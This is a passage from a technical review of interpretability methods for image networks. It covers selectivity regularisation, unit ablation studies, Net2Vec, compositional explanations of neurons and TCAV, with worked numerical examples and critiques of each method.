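Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop such units in the first place, because the other units learned their jobs with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimized

ordinary classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

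A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. With α = 0, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall as low as 0.12 before accuracy dropped below its original level. Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 did not lower its accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and with α = 5 the ResNet18 reached only about 25%.

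A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than just moving it. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Network Dissection finds most of its object detectors in late layers, so the layers that matter most for concept inventories may have kept much of their class information in combinations of units.

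These experiments show that a network can classify images well without strongly class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. A bed detector shared by several classes could also remain in a network trained with a moderate penalty on class selectivity.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that how much class-selective units matter also depends on the layer and the stage of training. They removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle parts of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, but in the last part it did more. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers, but they removed units one at a time, which may have hidden the importance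 of units with similar functions.

Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity from the beginning, the networks learned less well, but suppressing it after the first pass through the training data made little difference. Some selective units in a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage when they were useful, and an inventory would list them like any others.

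### The units behind "ski resort"

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues both labelled units and removed them. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The labels came from a segmentation model, a second network that marks the pixels belonging to each concept, rather than from the human outlines of objects used in the original Network Dissection. This let the researchers use any photograph as a probe image. They put the number of concepts at 1,825.

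Most of the concepts added to Broden's 1,197 aren't new words. The model could detect 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours (which actually add up to 1,823). Bau and colleagues had added four "parts" for each object class: its top, bottom, left and right half. If every object got all four, these account for 1,340 of the parts, leaving fewer than 500 other concepts.

Some low scores may also be due to errors in the segmentation model's output, since its average IoU on objects was only 23.4%. Unit 150 had an IoU of only 9% with airplanes, but a threshold on its activation distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

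The units of this layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The researchers removed the units one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers had not used the labels to select these units, so this is good evidence that the labels describe something relevant to the classification.

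They then removed groups of units, ranking them on training images and measuring the effect on separate validation images:

| Units in the layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

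The middle column gives ski resorts and other scenes equal weight, so a network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of the ski resorts. That share falls to 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Keeping only those 20 units reduced accuracy by just 3.6 points compared with the full network.

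The 20 units also help the network recognize scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered average accuracy over the 365 classes by 0.7 points, or about 256 points summed across classes, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of those. The 20 units alone are not a working scene classifier, because with the other 492 removed, the network can still separate ski resorts from other scenes but can hardly tell the other scenes apart.

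Bau and colleagues found further evidence by attacking the classifier. They used an algorithm that had no concept labels to make tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. The changes lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one.

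These results show that the network depends largely on a small group of units to recognize each class. They are weaker evidence of how good the labels are, because the accuracy figures for the groups of 20 would be the same if none of those units had a label.

### Units without a good label

For each unit, the researchers also counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units important to many classes tended to match a concept better than units important to one class or none.

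With four places for important units in each of 365 classes, there are 1,460 places for 512 units, an average of nearly three per unit. Units important to one class or none are therefore below average. This might suggest that the unnamed units don't matter much and that the concept list misses little of importance.

But the count measures how widely a unit is useful, not how much damage its removal does. A unit that is indispensable to just one class has a count of one, while a unit that ranks fifth for fifty classes has a count of zero.

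The concept list itself could also produce this pattern if it covers features that many classes share but tends to miss those that set a single class apart. People have common words for things that appear in many places, such as trees, snow and houses, and detectors for these things help with many kinds of scene. A unit useful for only one class might respond to something more specific, such as the way rows of seats curve in a stadium. The list has no word for that, so the unit would get a poor score even if the network could hardly recognize stadiums without it.

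Removing units one by one can't settle the matter either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that high-weight neurons dominated when the researchers judged each neuron's importance individually, but that lower-weight neurons made a growing contribution as a group. Units without a good label might behave the same way, although weights aren't labels. A better test would remove all the units below the IoU cut-off together, remove an equal number of labelled units from another copy of the network, and compare the losses class by class.

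### Removing trees from generated images

A classifier outputs only a set of scores, so even a successful ablation leaves some doubt about what the unit contributed. When researchers remove a unit from an image generator, they can see what is missing from the picture.

Bau and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The generator learns, without labels, to produce images that resemble a collection of photographs. The question for a generator's "lamp" unit is whether it helps draw lamps, since it is active before the image exists and so can't be detecting them.

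They generated images of churches, used the segmentation model to mark the trees, and found the 20 units in one layer whose activations best matched the tree regions. Removing those units reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

This experiment tests the labels more directly than the ski resort one did, because the researchers selected units that matched "tree" and their prediction that trees would disappear could have failed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) are otherwise critical of work on single units, but they praise an earlier article on this method for making causal predictions of this kind. They propose a similar test for classifiers. Removing units that respond to curves should hurt the recognition of round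 objects, in proportion to how selective the units are.

The tree result is partly circular because the same kind of segmentation model chose the units and counted the trees. If it mislabeled some bushes as trees, the error would affect both steps. But the pictures also changed visibly, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The researchers also tested switching units on. When they forced 20 door units to high values at a chosen place in the image, a door usually appeared if the place was on a building, in a style and size that suited the building. A door almost never appeared in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the door units therefore depends on what the other units around them are doing.

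The inventory also doesn't fully explain how the generator draws things. Removing the 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels in place. In a second generator, trained on kitchens, unit 314 matched windows, and its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must have drawn them. Those units may have had another label or none, and an inventory that labels each unit by its best match would not show that they help draw windows.

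### Ablation studies from 2026

Recent work has found that some labelled units matter a great deal and others don't. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automatically described the components of trained networks, including the main class each one responds to. Zeroing the components selected for a class lowered its accuracy by 38.3 points, while zeroing a comparison set lowered it by 3.6 points. The descriptions came from activations and validation-set statistics without human annotation, so the result is evidence about class labels, not concepts such as "snow".

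*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested an ordinary concept, faces. The researchers suppressed the top 10% of the face-selective units in the image-processing part of a model and concluded that face recognition depends on the cluster of face-selective units. When they instead pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards "face", the model reported faces for nearly everything.

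*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise, in a network that reconstructs images. Restoring only those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

*LINE* (2026) removes the named concept from the image, instead of removing the unit, and checks whether the unit's activation falls. This tests whether the concept activates the unit, but not what the unit contributes to the output. If the activation doesn't fall, the result is hard to interpret, because the image generator sometimes fails to remove the concept or adds artefacts.

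Redundancy remains the main difficulty with removing single units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language-model unit that distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words. Removing the unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions, which the researchers attribute to many units carrying the same distinction. They argue that removing single units systematically understates a feature's importance, so one has to remove the direction that those units share.

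## Combining units and combining labels: Net2Vec and compositional explanations

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label, so it misses concepts that a network represents with several units together and misdescribes units that respond to several things. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for the combination of units that best fits a label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked instead for the combination of labels that best fits a unit. Both methods take their labels from Broden, so neither can name a concept that Broden lacks, although the label combinations sometimes reveal that such a concept exists.

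### Fitting several units to one label

Fong and Vedaldi note that a layer of AlexNet has a few hundred units at most, while a network may need far more concepts than that to interpret a complicated scene. It would then have to represent at least some of those concepts with combinations of units.

To find the combinations, they first set a threshold T for each unit, as in Network Dissection, so that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed it. An algorithm then learns one weight w for each unit from images in which people have outlined the concept. The prediction for a pixel is

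M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k] )

The square bracket is 1 where unit *k* exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The pixel counts as part of the concept if that number is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a unit that responds to dogs' faces, 1.5 for a fur unit and −1.8 for a sheep unit. At a pixel where only the fur unit is active, the sum is 1.5 and the pixel counts as dog. If the sheep unit is active there too, the sum is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and the pixel no longer counts as dog.

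Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether they could use a weighted sum to predict if a concept occurs anywhere in an image. They averaged each unit's activations over the whole image, without applying a threshold. This test is a linear probe like those Alain and Bengio used. Concept activation vectors, published in the same year as Net2Vec, use a similar idea.

The outlining test covered the 682 Broden concepts with outlines, and the presence test covered 1,189. In both tests, Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and scored them on another. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet.

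| Test | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting its presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The other 24.3% of concepts in conv5 don't necessarily have a unit to themselves. A single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so the best possible combination fits the training images at least as well as the best unit. When the learned combination does worse, the algorithm either failed to find good weights or found weights that don't carry over to new images. Fong and Vedaldi traced these cases to concepts with very few examples and to objects that cover less than 1% of the image.

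The number of units a concept needs is better evidence of how widely it is spread across them. Net2Vec kept only the units with the largest weights, relearned their weights, and added units until the score stopped improving. In conv5, which has 256 units, outlining materials and parts took 8 units, objects 16 and colours 128.

The figure for colours is partly due to the threshold. Each unit's mask is so small that it would take about 18 of them to cover an average colour, even if they never overlapped. The best single unit for "dog" also misses the dog completely in many images because none of its activations there reach the threshold.

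The presence test has no threshold, and results for most types of concept still improved up to about 50 units (scenes needed only about 15). So the information really is spread out. As with any probe, that doesn't prove that the network uses all 50 units. But when Bau and colleagues ablated tree units, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, which suggests that networks do use many units for one concept.

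Network Dissection had found few object detectors in networks trained without human labels. When Fong and Vedaldi combined units, the scores of these networks rose five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels. Some of the concepts that seemed to be missing from the networks trained without labels were probably represented by combinations of units.

### Shared units and unused units

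Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was the best match for. In the outlining test, with 682 concepts and 256 units, the average in conv5 was about 2.7 concepts per unit. But some units were the best match for many concepts, and in nearly every layer a substantial share of units were the best match for none.

They suggest that the units without a concept probably don't help detect highly discriminative features. The count probably can't establish this, because a unit that always comes second would never be chosen, and neither would a unit that is the network's best detector of something Broden doesn't label.

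Unit 66 in conv5 is an example of sharing. It responds to sheep, horses and cows, and the images suggest that it detects the torso of a grazing animal. Broden has labels for torsos and for each of the three animals, but none for this combination. Listing the unit under "sheep" would be wrong, and listing it under all three animals would suggest that it detects three separate things.

### Weights as a map of concepts

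Each concept now has a list of weights, one per unit, so Fong and Vedaldi could measure how similar two concepts are inside the network by computing the cosine similarity of their lists. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. In the outlining test, the nearest concept to "dog" was "cat", at 0.81. In the presence test, it was "muzzle", at 0.73, followed by "paw".

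The two tests probably caused much of this difference. For the outlining test, the algorithm learned the weights for "dog" only from images with dogs, so the weights had to separate dogs from lawns and sofas but rarely from cats. For the presence test, muzzles and paws appear in the same photographs as dogs, so the same weights work for all of them.

Fong and Vedaldi also tried arithmetic on the weights. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came out closest to "sky", which is sensible, but the similarity was only 0.17. The nearest of 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically score higher, at about 0.2. The only evidence is therefore that the right word ranked first, which is weak because they show only four such sums.

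A single list of weights per concept can also hide differences within the concept. For example, a network may represent nearby cars differently from distant ones. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) learned separate weights for every image and looked at how they clustered. In the object-detection network DETR, the weights for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. They report that learning one list of weights from as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller clusters.

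This can reveal unlabelled distinctions, but only within a labelled concept. The groups also need checking, because each set of weights separates a car from the background of one photograph. Two groups of cars may differ because the network distinguishes two kinds of car or because one group's photographs show motorways. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this sensitivity to backgrounds an advantage because it can expose a network's bias.

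### Fitting several labels to one unit

Mu and Andreas still described one unit at a time, but with longer descriptions. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They used the ADE part of Broden, which has 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours.

Compositional explanations describe a unit with a formula that combines labels using AND, OR and NOT. Each label corresponds to a set of pixels, so each formula does too. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labeled "water" or "river", minus the blue ones. A formula's score is the IoU between its pixels and the unit's mask, which again covers the top 0.5% of activations.

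Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search first scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every label with each operator, scores the results, and keeps the ten best again. It repeats this step until the formulas have ten labels.

Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049, just above the cut-off of 0.04. The formula "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" raises the IoU to 0.12. A ten-label formula that also includes baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings, raises it to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was a poor description that fit better than any other single label.

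A made-up example shows why the score rises so much. Suppose the unit's mask has 1,000 pixels, and bullrings cover 300 pixels, 60 of them inside the mask. The IoU is 60 / (1,000 + 300 − 60) = 0.048. If pitches and volleyball courts cover another 700 pixels, 160 of them inside the mask, the formula combining all three labels has an IoU of 220 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 220) = 0.124.

If the current IoU is s, adding pixels with OR raises it whenever more than s/(1 + s) of them lie in the unit's mask. At an IoU of 0.12, that threshold is about 11%, so adding a label to the formula can raise the IoU even if the mask misses nearly nine tenths of the pixels the label adds.

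Conversely, excluding pixels with NOT raises the score whenever less than s/(1 + s) of them lie in the mask. This makes NOT easy to misread. Mu and Andreas describe unit 106 as detecting sports fields except football fields. But at an IoU of 0.16, excluding football fields would raise the score even if 13% of the excluded pixels were in the mask, compared with 0.5% of all pixels. The unit could be about 25 times as active on football fields as on an average part of an image and still get "NOT football field" in its formula.

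The mean IoU across all units rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and hardly rose after that. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-label formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things.

| Judgement | Units | Example of the type |
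|---|---|---|
| Related labels | 50 | medina OR kasbah OR alley |
| Unrelated labels with a common visual feature | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A label with an exception | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Unrelated things | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

### The vertical-rails unit

Mu and Andreas looked at the images for the unit explained as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and concluded that it detects vertical rails. Cradles have slats, fire escapes have railings, and the buses presumably have something similar in their doors or windows. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search approximated one by combining labels for seemingly unrelated objects that often have them.

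Network Dissection would have given this unit one label or none, and neither result would have shown that anything was missing. The three objects in the formula have no obvious connection in meaning, which may lead a person to look for a visual one. But they can't determine from the formula alone whether the unit responds to vertical rails, to some other feature the three objects share, or to three separate features.

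The formula is also a poor substitute for the missing label. It includes bus roofs and cradle blankets, which have no rails, and leaves out prison bars and picket fences. A correct label would probably have had a higher IoU.

Other units in Mu and Andreas's appendix look similar. The researchers interpret "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers" as horizontal lines, "slum OR toilet OR pantry" as debris, and "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct" as dome-like things. Units of this kind made up 28 of the 128 in the sample, or 22%. If the sample is representative, Broden lacks the right word for about 112 of the layer's 512 units, counting only those whose features the researchers recognised.

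This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 40 "polysemantic" units may detect a single feature that nobody spotted, since the rails unit also looks polysemantic until someone thinks of rails. The researchers may also have read a theme like "dome-like things" into a row of pictures. Mu and Andreas describe no check on their 128 units like the one in the 2014 study of scene networks, where workers marked the images that didn't fit.

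"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used the formulas to predict mistakes. Pasting a cradle into a photograph of a street could change the network's answer to "fire escape", depending on the cradle's size and position. Turning the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto", as expected if a unit for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole". This edit also worked on several other networks.

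These are good predictions to get right, but the cradle experiment can't settle what the unit detects. It should succeed whether the unit detects rails or detects cradles and fire escapes for unrelated reasons. One could distinguish these explanations by showing the network a picket fence, which has vertical rails but no label from the formula, and a cradle with solid sides.

### Longer formulas

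The ten-label formulas score higher than the three-label ones, but the extra labels may add little. For unit 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar" has an IoU of 0.106. Seven more terms, including "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer", raise it to 0.107. For unit 24, which Mu and Andreas consider polysemantic, going from one label to ten raises the IoU from 0.053 to 0.060.

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the score, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one beats it. The search also chooses and scores the formulas on the same images. With over a thousand labels, many rare, some will overlap with the mask in a few photographs by chance. Holding back some of the images, as Fong and Vedaldi did, would show which terms still improve the score on new photographs.

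Longer formulas also make units look more distinctive. With single labels, 15 of the 512 units were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one unit. With three labels, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation. But there are billions of possible three-label formulas, so even units that differ only by noise would rarely get the same one.

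Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed comparing descriptions by detection accuracy. This is the share of images containing what the formula describes in which the unit's mask overlaps it. By IoU, three-label formulas scored higher than single labels for 99.8% of the ResNet-18 units. By detection accuracy, they scored higher for only 43% of the ResNet-18 units and 61% of the AlexNet units.

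Detection accuracy is itself biased towards short formulas. If a unit responds in 60% of the images with bullrings and 40% of those with pitches, "bullring" scores 60% and "bullring OR pitch" scores between 40% and 60%, although the longer formula is the better description. The measure also ignores activations outside the formula, so a unit that was active everywhere would get a perfect score for any label. Still, it does show that the near-unanimous win by IoU is weak evidence of which description is better.

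### What chance would produce

A formula chosen without looking at the unit would score very low. Even one that covered every pixel would have an IoU of only 0.005, because the unit's mask contains 0.5% of the pixels. The mean of 0.059 for single labels is therefore far above what an arbitrary label would get. It is harder to estimate how high the best of many thousands of formulas would score if the unit's activations were random.

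La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) come closest to providing a control in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They wanted to describe more than the top 0.5% of activations, so they divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-label formula for each. For the lowest range, the search repeatedly returned formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". On untrained networks, it returned formulas like these for every range. They concluded that these are default labels that the search returns when activations are random.

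In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were default labels, compared with 37% for the next range, 1% for the middle one and none for the two highest. This makes the formulas for high activations more credible, since random activations produce a different sort of formula.

But the default labels also had the highest scores. The mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. This is possible because the IoU expected by chance increases with the size of the regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover 43% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.27. A high IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the regions are.

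We also can't tell from the default labels how much of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is due to chance. To estimate that, one could shuffle a unit's activation maps, so that each map is paired with the wrong photograph, and run the same search again. If the shuffled maps gained nearly as much from ten labels as the real ones do, the extra labels would be mostly noise. Shuffling would keep the size and shape of the masks, while using an untrained network as the baseline might change them.

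Units also looked less consistent across the wider range of activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas for all five ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with 31% when Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because La Rosa and colleagues used a much stricter standard and warn that these judgements are subjective. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. A label that fits a unit's highest activations may therefore be wrong for its lower ones.

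### Better searches and longer lists

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops combinations that score poorly at first but would have improved with more labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced a search that rules out most formulas without scoring them and always finds the best formula of up to three labels. On Broden, this took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit.

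Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The scores barely changed. For those ResNet-18 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077, so beam search does not explain the low scores of compositional explanations. Longer formulas could score higher, but La Rosa and Gilpin note that their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would approach 1 if length were unlimited. High scores would then be easy to get but hard to interpret.

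Beam search and the optimal search sometimes give explanations with the same IoU but different meanings. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so this is untested. The optimal search described the same unit as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

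A better search still can't find "vertical rails" if nobody has outlined any. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human outlines with a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary text. The user types in a list of concepts, and the model marks them in the images. In the highest of the five activation ranges, the resulting formulas had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human outlines. The user can then read the formulas, add a concept and run the search again.

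With this method, someone who suspected that a unit detects vertical rails could test it in an afternoon. The model gives each pixel only one concept from each group, so a slat can't count as both "cradle" and "vertical rails" if the two are in the same group. They would therefore have to list "vertical rails" in a separate group with other patterns. They would also have to check that the model can find vertical rails, and to have thought of that concept in the first place.

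## TCAV: concepts defined by example images

Network Dissection and the methods built on it can match a unit only to a concept that someone has already outlined or labelled in many images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test for a new concept, such as "vertical rails", without any outlines. The user collects a few dozen photographs of vertical rails, and a simple classifier turns them into a direction in the network's activation space. The user can then calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class, such as "fire escape".

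The direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV), and the whole procedure is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It works on an already trained network, and the concept needn't be among the training labels. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept, found with a search engine. Users can therefore test as many concepts as they like, but each concept requires its own set of images, and each result applies only to that concept.

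TCAV also accounts for the layers after the one under study, unlike the IoU in Network Dissection, so it can give some evidence of whether a concept affects the network's output.

### From images to a direction

A CAV for "striped" takes three steps:

1. Collect a set of striped images and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. In a convolutional layer, this means every unit's value at every position, written as one long vector per image.
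3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images.

A CAV is much longer than a Net2Vec vector, which has one weight per unit. For a layer with 256 units and 13 × 13 activation maps, a CAV has 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 weights, one for each activation.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Its length is 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the first activation by 0.08 and the second by 0.06 is a step of length 0.1 towards "striped".

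### From a direction to a score

The next step is to calculate how the score for a class would respond. For an image x, class k and concept C, Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity as

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v_C

Here f(x) is the layer's vector of activations, h_k is the part of the network that calculates the score for class k from them, and v_C is the CAV. The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding the products gives how fast the score changes as the activations move in the CAV's direction.

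If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.3, −0.1), the sensitivity is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18

so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For a second photograph with the gradient (0.1, −0.4), it is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16

and the same step lowers the score. The gradient can differ between images because later layers set negative activations to zero, and which activations are negative depends on the image.

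The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. Suppose ten zebra photographs have these sensitivities:

0.18, −0.16, 0.05, 0.22, 0.01, −0.03, 0.11, 0.30, 0.02, 0.07

Eight are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a step towards the concept nearly always raises the class score, and a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

A score near 0 usually means the step lowers the class score. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that sensitivities of exactly zero also produce a score of 0, because they don't count as positive. A concept with no effect can therefore look like one that lowers the class score.

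### Repeated runs and the significance test

Any set of images will produce a CAV, even a random one. With 30 concept images and 30 random images, the classifier has to separate 60 points in a space of 43,264 dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always split so few points into any two groups, just as a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two. Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that the concept images have anything in common.

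A classifier's accuracy on images held back from training is better evidence. Kim and colleagues found that it was high for colours in every layer and rose in later layers for objects and people.

A meaningless CAV can also have an extreme TCAV score. If all zebra photographs have nearly the same gradient, most directions will raise the zebra score for nearly all of them or lower it for nearly all of them. A random direction will then often score close to 1 or 0.

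Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. Random directions should average 0.5 because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, and both directions are equally likely. They also halve the usual significance threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses.

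With 500 runs, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2 / √500 ≈ 0.009, so the average is more than three standard errors above 0.5. The t-test's threshold here is only about 2.2 standard errors, so the concept would count as significant even though its average score is barely different from that of a random direction.

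The test also can't show that the CAV represents the concept the user had in mind, because it replaces the random images on every run but keeps the same concept images. If the concept set is 30 arbitrary photographs that happen to contain more grass than most, most runs will compare them with random images that have less grass. The CAVs will then tend to point towards grass, and the score for the class "golf course" may be consistently high, whatever the user calls the set.

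### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. These are trained with images of the competing concepts in place of the random images. A relative CAV for "striped" might separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones.

The relative score for "striped" can be high even when stripes lower the class score. Suppose moving towards "striped" lowers the class score at a rate of 0.1 and moving towards "dotted" lowers it at a rate of 0.5. The relative direction points towards stripes and away from dots, so moving along it can raise the class score.

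With only two concepts, the relative scores also add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), because one CAV is the reverse of the other. One concept will usually score higher even if neither matters much and the network depends mostly on a third concept outside the comparison.

### Zebras, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. For zebras, "striped" was the most important texture in every result that passed the significance test. "Dotted" scored highly in one layer of GoogLeNet, but that result failed the test. "Red" was important for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds.

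These results mainly check the method, since most people would have guessed them. A more informative result is that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its class labels. TCAV also linked ping-pong balls to a particular race, as other researchers had suspected from looking at examples.

In Kim and colleagues' TCAV tests, "arms" was more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. An earlier image generated to look like a dumbbell to a network had included an arm holding it, so they were using TCAV to measure a link that someone had already suspected.

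### Captioned images and a medical classifier

It's hard to judge such results without knowing what the network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore made a dataset of zebra, cab and cucumber pictures, each with a caption written at the bottom. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. At 0% noise, every cab picture had the caption "cab". At 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of pictures.

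A network could learn to recognise the picture, the word or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues removed the captions and measured accuracy again. All four networks still recognised cabs easily, so the picture must have been enough. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks trained with noisier captions, which suggests that these networks relied more on the picture.

TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely followed this pattern. This is the best evidence in the article that the scores reflect what a network uses, but the ground truth is only approximate. A network that can recognise a cab from either the picture or the word will stay accurate without the caption, even though it used the caption when there was one. Removing units has the same problem when several units do the same job.

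Kim and colleagues also asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to interpret saliency maps for two of these networks. A saliency map shows how important each pixel of an image is to the network's answer. Each worker did six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

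Workers using the saliency maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The workers never saw any TCAV scores, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but doesn't test whether people interpret TCAV correctly.

The last experiment involved a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. Doctors base these grades on specific signs, which Kim and colleagues used as concepts. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

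A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with higher grades also had a relatively high score for grade 1. This is consistent with the network often giving grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1. The medical expert working with Kim and colleagues said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

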